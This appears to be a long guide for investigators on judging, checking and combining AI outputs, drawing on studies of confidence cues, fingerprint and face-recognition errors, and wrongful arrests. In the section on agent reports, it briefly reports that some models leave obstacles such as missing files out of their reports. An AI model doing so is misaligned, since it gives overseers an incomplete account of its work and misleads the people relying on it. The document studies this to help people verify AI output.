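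A more basic problem in those interviews was that people disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked its work. Several changed their interpretation during a single interview. An investigator who thinks "85%" means the assistant has checked the register has less reason to check the register themselves.

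Hedges can also mislead people if they appear in the wrong places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked 210 people in Britain to read recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle pieces to place. Participants judged whether the model had chosen the right piece and whether to proceed. The model had chosen correctly only 36% of the time.

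| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges that researchers added only to wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The ordinary message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

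With the ordinary message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges helped a great deal when the researchers, who knew the answers, added them to about half the wrong moves. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, people also rejected many more right moves. They accepted right moves with such a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves without it.

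That doesn't prove that a model's own hedges are worse than none, because the overall difference from the description alone could have been chance. The test was also hard because, on the moves used in the experiment, the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones, though they did better across the full set of recordings. A model that was better at separating them would hedge in more useful places.

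Earlier research has also had mixed results. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues review, highlighting the uncertain parts of an output led people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which people followed confidence scores but their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

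The finding about precise descriptions is probably the most useful of these results for an investigator, because such descriptions improved people's judgment without requiring the model to detect its own errors. Instead of "I found the brother-in-law's company", which gives an investigator nothing to compare, a model could write "I matched the surname and town, but the register gives no date of birth", which shows that the match could be a different man.

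Another approach is to explain where the uncertainty comes from. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes work on this for automated fact-checking. Sun warns that an explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its output, which may give users unjustified confidence. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a tool that picks out doubtful passages in a long answer, ranks them and suggests how to respond to each. Eighteen people checked answers more efficiently with it than with confidence cues alone. The sample is small, but the idea suits investigators who have time to check only, say, five of the 40 claims in a summary.

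### What happens to "probably" on its way to a decision

Intelligence agencies had trouble with probability words long before language models existed. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

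People differ partly because these words have no fixed boundaries, and they also adjust a word to what it describes. "Likely" tends to suggest a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one, and the seriousness of the outcome can also affect how people read it. A detective who has seen dozens of officials hide companies behind relatives may therefore read "the official probably controls this supplier" as a stronger claim than a newcomer would.

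Differences in how people read probability words can add up when a judgment passes through several people. Suppose an AI assistant writes "probably" about the supplier, and its answers with that word have been right 60% of the time on the agency's closed cases. The analyst reads "probably" as 75% and writes "likely", which covers 55% to 80% in the official American scale. The head of the agency reads "likely" as 85% and suspends the supplier's contracts. The estimate has risen from 60% to 85% without any new evidence, even though everyone has used the words in a normal way.

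Putting numbers beside the words reduces this problem. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied how people in 24 countries understood the probability terms in reports on climate change. People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than intended, and adding numerical ranges narrowed the gap. But a number also needs a label, as the interviews about "85%" show. The analyst in the example could write: "The assistant called this probable. On 50 earlier ownership questions, its 'probable' answers were right 30 times." The analyst should give their own estimate, which draws on the rest of the evidence, as a separate figure.

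### Judging one's own work

Investigators who use AI also need to know how good their finished work is. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge this, using 20 logic questions from the American law school entrance test. In the first of two studies, 246 people answered the questions with GPT-4o, sending it at least one message per question. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. Their confidence in an answer was only weakly related to whether it was right, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones (AUROC 0.62). When describing how they had used the chatbot, 59% reported relying on it heavily, often pasting in the question and taking its answer.

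The second study added a group without AI and promised people money for estimating their scores accurately.

| | With GPT-4o (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The paper's title fits these numbers well, since people did better with AI but were no better at judging how they had done. The numbers don't show that AI made people more overconfident, because the group without it overestimated its performance by just as much. The first study did suggest a larger bias with AI, but its comparison group was an earlier sample tested under different conditions.

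People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, so it is weak evidence against teaching people about AI. People also rated their own knowledge, and anyone inclined to rate themselves highly would do so both there and when estimating their test scores. Technical knowledge had no clear relationship with how many questions people got right or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so it is safer to conclude that knowing about AI didn't help.

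People can also underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants slightly underestimated their scores on a final test, by an average of 0.53 questions in the group that had only an AI assistant and 0.93 in the group without one. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Whether people rate themselves too high or too low may depend more on the task than on whether they use AI.

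### Do experts judge better?

Experts can compare the output with knowledge that most of these participants lacked. Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to mark doubtful passages in AI-written articles. Those who knew something about a subject noticed conflicts with what they knew, while those who knew little often felt unsure about the whole text.

People who feel knowledgeable about a subject are not necessarily better at judging an AI's answers on it. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who expected to score above 50% on a subject with those who expected less. With GPT-3.5, the two groups' AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones were 0.60 and 0.58, and their calibration errors were almost the same. The participants were members of the public rating their own knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about experts such as a forensic accountant reading invoices. But the clinicians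 in the medical studies described earlier were experts, and they often kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI had the right one.

None of the experiments in this section tested working investigators. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, noted that it was unclear how analysts use a model's statements of uncertainty, and planned to interview some. Interviews could show whether analysts misread such statements, but measuring how well they judge accuracy would require testing them on cases with known answers.

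### Keeping score

People pay more attention to how a system performs than to its stated confidence. Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin found this in 2022 with an earlier kind of AI model. According to Poelitz and colleagues, stated confidence affected whether people believed a prediction was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. Warren and colleagues found something similar. Once participants learned whether the chatbot's answer was right, the display they had seen no longer mattered. Their trust rose by about 0.5 points on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.4 after a wrong one. An investigator who reacted this strongly to an assistant's latest mistake would be judging it on very little evidence.

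People judge a machine's accuracy better when they have a longer record of its performance. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds of practice at judging a simulated AI. In each round, participants saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots in a brief animation, along with its stated confidence. They guessed whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

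| The AI's stated confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | People's accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the right level | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

When the AI was overconfident, answers it gave with 75% confidence were right only about half the time, and most people learned to discount that confidence. Reversed confidence, where the AI was more often right when it was less confident, was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people in that group never reliably did.

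Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation in which c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's belief that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Someone who accepts the AI's stated confidence exactly has b = 0 and w = 1. Participants started with an average b of about 0.6, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. After each round, b changes by a fraction of the surprise, which is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. If two people learn at the same rate, one who was 90% sure that a wrong answer was right lowers their trust nine times as much as one who was 10% sure. A similar rule changes w.

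The experiment was much easier than real work. The AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have scored 97%, and feedback came within seconds. Investigators may wait months for feedback and may not remember by then how sure they were, which is a good reason to write down their confidence when they make a judgment.

In this practice, the investigator takes a set of outputs that someone can check, predicts how many are right, and compares the prediction with the result. The invented record below covers 120 answers an assistant gave in supplier cases.

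| Type of task | Answers | Predicted right | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading amounts from invoices | 60 | 51 (85%) | 58 (97%) |
| Matching names to the company register | 40 | 34 (85%) | 22 (55%) |
| Working out from emails who gives the orders | 20 | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) |
| All tasks | 120 | 97 (81%) | 91 (76%) |

The rows show that this investigator trusts the assistant too little with invoices and far too much with names. These errors nearly cancel out, so the investigator's overall judgment seems good. Their judgment on emails looks accurate, but with only 20 answers, the assistant's true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

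If investigators write down the probability that each of the machine's answers is right before checking it, they can also see whether they give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. They can test their judgment of their own work in the same way, by estimating how many of a report's findings will hold up before a colleague reviews it, then counting how many did.

Which answers go into the record matters as much as how accuracy is calculated from them. Investigators naturally check the outputs that look suspicious, but a record of only those would make the assistant seem less accurate than it is and would miss convincing errors. Some of the answers should therefore be chosen at random from all outputs, including those nobody doubted.

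## When should an investigator accept, check or reject an output?

An investigator who keeps a record of an assistant's past answers knows roughly how often it is wrong on each kind of task, but still has to decide whether to use, check or set aside the next answer. Automation bias leads some people to accept a wrong output, while others discard a correct one because they prefer their own first impression.

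### How a ranked list affects examiners

Police laboratories have used ranked computer outputs for decades. A fingerprint system compares a mark from a crime scene with a database of prints and returns a list of candidates, most similar first. An examiner then compares each candidate with the mark and decides that they match, that they don't, or that the comparison is inconclusive.

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether the order of the list changes these decisions. The 23 participants were working examiners qualified to testify in court. They made the comparisons during their normal casework and didn't know they were in a study. The researchers built lists of 10 or 20 candidates for 160 marks of medium or low quality, as described in a longer account, Dror and Wertheim's *Quantified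 Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011). About half the lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, low down or at the bottom. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons in total.

Examiners wrongly declared a match only 49 times, mostly with the first or second candidate. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had marked two or more candidates on one list as matches, although at most one could be correct, so some were probably accidental clicks. The other 12 errors also mostly involved candidates near the top of the list.

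The top candidates usually looked most like the mark, so false matches could have clustered near the top because of that resemblance as well as their position. A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence that position matters. The researchers shuffled some lists at random and false matches still clustered near the top, but the researchers did not analyse the shuffled lists separately.

Missed matches were much more common. Examiners failed to identify 502 of the 1,832 matching prints (27%). The position of the matching print made no overall difference to this figure, but in quick comparisons examiners were more likely to miss a match if it was below first place. They also spent longest on the first candidate.

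That fingerprint system is much older than today's AI. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports a similar test with face recognition, using 149 American adults recruited online. Participants compared a robber's face with three faces that software had supposedly picked out. The researchers randomly assigned the three faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber's, but they chose the three faces about equally often as the culprit.

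Information about the person had a stronger effect. In a second task, the researchers described one randomly chosen candidate as having committed similar crimes before. That candidate received 51% of the identifications, while the other two received 26% and 23%. All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet most participants identified one of them in each task.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores, shuffling the candidates and recording a judgment before revealing the computer's results. However, shuffling may make people more likely to miss a true match. In the second fingerprint experiment, the odds of a miss were about 47% higher when the list was shuffled, though a third experiment found no such difference.

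### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

By June 2026, 15 people in the United States were publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after incorrect face-recognition results, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). The lawsuit is on behalf of one of them, Robert Dillon. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, list other cases, and Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes Jalil Richardson's. In the cases below, police could have found evidence against the match before the arrest.

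| Person arrested | Contrary evidence that police did not obtain or act on | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | DNA and fingerprint results, which police did not wait for | Yu and Wessler |
| Porcha Woodruff | She was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect | Yu and Wessler |
| Trevis Williams | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect | Yu and Wessler |
| Kimberlee Williams | Social media posts placing her in Oklahoma during thefts in Maryland, and another person's name on a fraudulent cheque | Yu and Wessler |
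| Jalil Richardson | Time cards showing him at work, 400 miles from the crime | Reason |
| Robert Dillon | A witness's statement that the suspect was a regular customer at a restaurant 300 miles from Dillon's home | ACLU of Florida |

Dillon's lawsuit alleges that the detective also searched a database of number-plate readings, found no sign of Dillon's vehicles near the crime, and left this out of the arrest warrant application. The suspect had collected food ordered in advance, so the restaurant probably held payment details. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the lawsuit says police never requested them. These are one side's claims, and the court has not yet decided the case.

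In more than half of the 15 cases, police tried to confirm the match by showing a witness a photo line-up, but this was likely to support the match whether or not it was right. Face-recognition software picks people who look like the culprit. Police then add photographs of people who look like the person the software picked, and these people usually resemble the culprit less. A witness who chooses the closest face will therefore tend to choose the software's candidate, even if that person is innocent. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face-recognition result and a line-up.

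The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told a local television station that it would be wrong to assume face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. Reason found that a photo line-up was the only other investigative technique anyone had identified.

A rule that matches are "only leads" does little unless it specifies what officers must do next. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule when police arrested Dillon, but according to the lawsuit, the rule did not explain what evidence they needed before seeking a warrant. A police department in Florence, Kentucky, also treated matches as leads, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge allowed his case against the detective to proceed. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI",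 according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable.

In North Dakota, two police departments made different decisions about the same facial recognition match. West Fargo police ran a photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs from the internet. The software matched it to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors* says that West Fargo did not send the match to prosecutors but passed it to detectives in neighbouring Fargo. They sought her arrest, and she spent more than five months in jail.

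According to CNN's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026), Fargo's police chief said his department had also taken steps that did not involve AI, but it was unclear what other evidence tied Lipps to the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records. They can refile them, and in March 2026 the chief said police were still not certain whether she was involved. Lipps has since sued, alleging that no witness, transaction or record connected her to the thefts, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

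The chief acknowledged that detectives had overlooked steps. They had assumed that West Fargo used the state's face-recognition system, but it had used its own. Fargo now requires a unit commander to approve each search. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) quotes the chief as hoping that a supervisor would suggest other things to try before a case goes to prosecutors.

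These cases illustrate how errors get through, but their frequency is unknown. The Florida system that flagged Dillon handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and nobody knows how many arrests followed correct matches or how many mistakes never came to light. A Washington Post investigation found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after matches with no other evidence, according to Fortune (2025). The newspaper examined eight wrongful arrests and concluded that basic police work would probably have cleared most of those people before they were arrested (copy in the AI Incident Database).

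Military targeting raises the same concern, but the most serious recent case is disputed. During the war on Iran that began in February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports, based on American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, whose Maven system helped select targets, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. If old records did cause the strike, checking the target against those same records would not have prevented it.

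### Correct outputs that people reject

Rejecting a correct output seldom leads to a lawsuit. If a detective dismisses a true match, the case may stay unsolved, and nobody learns that the match was correct. Known failures in the field therefore make over-reliance seem like the only danger.

In experiments, by contrast, experts often failed to use correct outputs. The clinicians described earlier lost far more accuracy by keeping wrong diagnoses than by accepting wrong advice. In the fingerprint experiment, examiners missed about 26% of matching prints even when the computer had put them at the top of the list. Some of this caution is reasonable, since a low-quality mark may not support a firm conclusion.

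Examiners are also cautious about declaring a match when no AI is involved. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports a test in which 226 examiners wrongly excluded 9.5% of matching palm marks but wrongly declared a match in 0.7% of non-matching pairs. That balance makes sense if a declared match could send someone to prison. But *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) points out that missing a candidate can leave an offender free to commit more crimes.

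How sure an investigator needs to be depends on what they will do with the output. A 30% chance that an official's brother-in-law owns a supplier may justify spending an hour checking the company register, because a false lead does little harm there. The same 30% chance would be a poor reason to search his home. An investigator can therefore accept an output as a reason to look further but reject it as grounds for acting against someone.

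### Six analysts linking real crimes

In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed analysts using an AI tool on real crimes. The analysts work in the section of Britain's National Crime Agency that looks for serious sexual offences committed by the same unknown offender. They start with one offence and search a database of about 37,000 cases for others with similar and unusual behaviour.

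The agency and the researchers developed the tool together. It ranks other crimes by the probability that the same person committed them, and shows how much each of five features contributed: the offender's methods, the distance between the crimes, the time between them, the time of day and the victims' ages. Analysts can also open a "behavioural matrix", a table showing which behaviours occurred in each crime. The matrix contains case data but no AI predictions, and resembles the tables analysts already make by hand.

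Six analysts volunteered, three of them senior. Four worked through three crime series and two worked through two, in 16 sessions, most lasting 75 to 120 minutes. Each series came with a list of 20 possible links. At least one was real, but neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this. The researchers took notes, tracked the analysts' eye movements and mouse clicks, and gave them questionnaires after each session.

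The analysts looked most often at each case's reference number, which they needed to find the case in other databases. They also paid close attention to distance and the offender's methods, even for crimes low on the list, where they had stopped looking at the overall probability. They showed less interest in the other three features, so they may be slower to notice a mistake in those, though the study didn't test that.

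The analysts opened the behavioural matrix 279 times, and 260 of those times they compared the original offence with just one other. In 12 of the 16 sessions they opened it at least ten times. The researchers take this as evidence that analysts frequently checked the AI's suggestions. But habits varied widely. One analyst opened the matrix 38 times in a session, while another opened it only once in each of two sessions, for 19 and 11 seconds.

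The study also tested, by accident, whether participants would notice errors. A fault in the tool put wrong data in a chart comparing crimes on the five features. Participants noticed and told the researchers, who had to discard the results for that part of the tool. This is good evidence that at least some analysts were examining the outputs critically. It doesn't show what share of errors analysts catch, because errors that nobody noticed would not appear in the study.

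The main limitation is that the researchers did not measure how accurate the analysts' decisions were, so the published results don't show whether analysts found the real links, rejected the false ones or did better than they would have without the tool. Opening the matrix might have helped them correct mistakes, or only reassured them. They may also have checked more than usual because two researchers were watching them. The analysts found the tool easy to use but disagreed about how useful it was.

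### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when:

p × d × C > k

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would find the error, C is the cost of acting on the error, and k is the cost of the check.

Suppose an assistant reports that the brother-in-law owns the supplier, and there is a 5% chance that this is wrong. If it is wrong, the team would waste 200 hours on him. A three-hour check of the original share records would find 80% of such errors. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 hours, which is more than the check takes. If the chance of error were only 1%, the expected saving would be 1.6 hours, which is less than the check takes. The check saves time on average if the chance of error is above about 1.9%.

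Investigators can estimate the chance of error from their own records or from a test on closed cases. For a match from a large search, the chance of error also depends on the base rate.

Investigators may overlook d, the chance that a check finds an error. Rereading the assistant's summary might catch only 10% of wrong ownership claims, because the summary will look the same whether or not the claim is true. Rereading would then save an expected one hour, so it would not be worth spending three hours on. A photo line-up after a face-recognition match has the same weakness. A good check looks at something that would probably be different if the output were wrong, such as bank records showing where the person was that day.

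It often makes sense to start with a quick check. If a 20-minute call to the company registry would find half the errors, it would save five hours on average. If the call finds nothing wrong, the chance of error falls from 5% to about 2.6%. The three-hour check would still be worth making, since it would save about 4.1 hours on average, provided it finds the errors that the call missed as reliably as it finds others.

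A check can also lead an investigator to reject a correct output. Suppose the three-hour check causes 5% of true matches to be rejected, and each of those rejections adds 60 hours of work. The expected saving in the original example then falls by 0.95 × 0.05 × 60, or about 2.9 hours. The remaining saving of about 5.1 hours is still more than the three hours the check takes.

### Harms that hours can't measure

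An agency that weighed the time a check takes against only the hours an error would waste would check far too little, because errors can also harm people outside the agency. Lipps lost her home, her car and her belongings, according to her lawsuit, and Richardson said that he lost his job, his house and custody of two children.

Counting even part of the harm to others can change the answer. Lipps was in custody for about 163 days, or 3,900 hours. If an agency valued those hours the same as its investigators' time, a check that would catch 80% of errors would be worth up to 31 hours of an investigator's time, even if the chance of error were only 1%. This calculation still leaves out the fear, the stigma and the lost home. People are unlikely to all agree on how to weigh those harms against an investigator's time.

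A better approach is to require certain checks before any step that could do serious or irreversible harm, whatever the calculation suggests. Before an arrest, for example, an agency could require evidence of the suspect's whereabouts and a written list of anything that doesn't fit. Investigators can then use the formula to decide how to spend their time on less serious decisions.

Delay can do harm too. In a kidnapping, the victim could die while an investigator spends three hours checking an address. The investigator might send officers to watch the address while a colleague checks it, since watching does less damage than breaking down the wrong door. If no safer step is available, the investigator has to compare the harm from acting on a mistake with the harm from waiting.

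### Do people check more when they judge first?

One possible safeguard against over-reliance is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with people judging defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system made their judgments less accurate, especially when they saw it before making their own judgment.

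But people can start defending a judgment once they have recorded it, as the clinicians who kept wrong diagnoses may have done. Investigators could reduce this risk by writing down how sure they are and what evidence would change their mind, though this needs to be tested.

Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an output. An influential early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested three forms with 199 people making decisions about nutrition. Some decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more. Agencies that introduce such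 a design should therefore expect complaints and watch for staff getting round it.

### Paying people to think

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that over-reliance can be rational for the person doing the work. In their model, someone who wants to maximise their own reward will accept AI advice when:

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ / (γ + β)

λ is the effort of working out the answer, γ is the reward for being right, and β is the penalty for being wrong. If λ is 1 and γ + β is 10, a person who would be right 80% of the time alone will still accept advice that is right 75% of the time. The extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to them. Raising the stakes or making independent work easier reduces the problem.

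In one experiment, 180 people online had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. They could accept an AI image classifier's answer or work out their own. One group was paid only for correct answers. Another got part of its pay as a bonus for every correct answer it worked out independently, and a third got such a bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence. All groups could earn the same maximum.

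| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance of the AI's answers, but some of this reduction was superficial. Participants sometimes chose to work out an answer and then submitted the AI's anyway, most often when every image carried a bonus. Some said they did it for the money.

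The evidence for better accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports the differences as statistically significant, but the overall gain from the targeted bonus was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The gain on images where people usually beat the AI was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, but still uncertain.

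A police force is unlikely to pay detectives a bonus for each match they reject, and such a bonus would encourage them to reject correct matches. The force could instead give them time to check matches and credit them for the errors they find. Rewarding them for the number of checks would encourage the same perfunctory checking as the bonus on every image.

### Tracing claims to original records

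Another remedy is to trace each important claim to the record it rests on. To check the assistant's claim that the brother-in-law owns 60% of the supplier, the investigator opens the share register, confirms the figure, and checks the date and the identity of the person named. A link to another summary isn't enough, because the second summary may repeat the first one's mistake.

Tracing a claim to its source works best when the model has invented the claim or misread the source. It is less useful if the original record is false or out of date, and it can't reveal a relevant document that the assistant never mentioned. The experiment with everyday tasks also showed that people often don't open the sources. An agency could require tracing for any claim that supports an arrest, a search or a published accusation, and leave the rest to the investigator's judgment.

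### Delegating a task and adopting an answer

Deciding whether to accept an AI's answer is different from deciding whether to let the AI act without supervision. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both decisions in two trivia tournaments. The 23 human players were experienced, and some had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old.

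In one type of round, an AI could answer before its human teammates had seen what it would say, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could mute an AI if they didn't trust it. Eight of the nine teams gained points from muting, but they rarely chose the best moment. In 73% of cases they muted the AI too late, often after it had lost them points. In 18% they muted it too early, by nearly ten questions on average, and missed out on correct answers it would have given.

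In the other type of round, the players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs, and then made a final decision. Their first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen AI was right 59% of the time, and their final answers were right 81% of the time. This was slightly better than the 78% the teams would have scored by always picking the better of the two AIs, so they achieved complementarity. The question writers had deliberately chosen subjects on which people and AI have different weaknesses, which probably made complementarity easier to achieve.

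Both kinds of reliance error were rare, with teams missing 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer and giving up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.5% of the time. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer about 60% of the time, because the agreement had made the team more confident in its mistake. An investigator who suspects the brother-in-law should be as careful with an assistant that agrees as with one that disagrees, particularly if the prompt revealed the suspicion.

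Players learned to choose better between the AIs when the two disagreed. Confidence scores helped little, and when players relied on them to revise an answer, they were right only 52% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful and were associated with players abandoning wrong answers more often. But players were drawn to superficial features, such as quotations, that were poor signs of a correct answer.

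Skill at trivia did not guarantee good use of AI. One strong team rejected too much correct advice, and a weak team accepted too much wrong advice. With only nine teams, this evidence is suggestive at best. The players also found out the right answers quickly, whereas an investigator might wait years.

### What an agent's report leaves out

Checking an agent's report is harder than checking a single answer, because every statement in it can be true while something important is missing. An agent that could not open a supplier's 2024 accounts might write that it found no payments to an official. The investigator would need to know that the agent never read those accounts to understand how little that finding means.

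Recent models still make this kind of omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had, but in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. It should therefore help if the brief asks the agent to list any obstacles, but the list may not be complete.

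There is little evidence on how well people catch such problems. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for investigations that use public information and for related work on cyber threats. The review found that evaluation by human analysts was largely absent, and that researchers had focused much less on verification and reporting than on collection and analysis. More than 20 of the studies named invented information as a concern, but only one measured how often it occurred across an investigative system's whole process. The rate was 4% under favourable conditions.

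Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification. This precaution is sensible, but the studies they reviewed offer little evidence that analysts can verify the results reliably.

An investigator can start by comparing the report with the original brief. If the brief named 12 directors and the report discusses 10, the other two need an explanation. The investigator can then compare the files the agent was supposed to read with the files it opened. The document system's access log is better for this than the agent's summary of its work, since an agent that did not report a failure may also have left it out of the summary.

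Searches that found nothing deserve particular attention, because they leave no claim to trace. The investigator can repeat a few of them with different spellings of a name, and can read a random sample of the documents that the agent did not open. Suppose the agent opened 500 of the 4,000 invoices, and the investigator reads 50 of the other 3,500 and finds nothing relevant. The true share of relevant documents among those 3,500 could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the sample size, which is 6%, or 210 invoices. Reading 300 without finding anything would lower that limit to 1%, or about 35 invoices.

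An agency can test the AI agent more directly by adding known links to a copy of an old case file. If the agent reports seven of ten planted links, the true share it finds could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, because ten is a small sample. The agency can also give the agent's report to investigators who don't know about the planted links and count how many of the omissions they notice.

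## How should an investigator combine a machine output with other evidence and judgment?

An investigator who accepts an output still has to decide what it adds to the rest of the evidence. Suppose an analyst has read a supplier's contracts and thinks there is a 70% chance that an official secretly owns the supplier, while a model given the invoices outputs 80%. Without any evidence, both estimates would have been 50%. The investigator can combine the two estimates in several ways.

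| Method | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one judgment | 70% or 80% | Past results show that one judge is much better at this kind of question |
| Average the two | 75% | Both read the same evidence, and each makes some random errors |
| Take a weighted average, with the model counting twice as much as the analyst | 77% | Both read the same evidence, but the model has been more accurate |
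| Multiply likelihood ratios | 90% | Each read different evidence |

When averaging two estimates, an investigator can weight each source by its past accuracy or, if its confidence is well calibrated, by its confidence in this case. But an average always falls between the two estimates, and two independent pieces of evidence that point the same way should be more convincing together than either is alone. Unlike averaging, multiplying their likelihood ratios reflects this.

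### Multiplying the evidence

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 70% is odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and 80% is odds of 4. The rule for combining evidence is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the analyst's evidence × likelihood ratio of the model's evidence

The prior odds are the odds before anyone saw the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If the prior odds are 1, the analyst's 70% implies a likelihood ratio of 2.33 for the contracts, and the model's 80% implies a ratio of 4 for the invoices. The posterior odds are then 1 × 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, which is a probability of 9.33 / 10.33, or about 90%.

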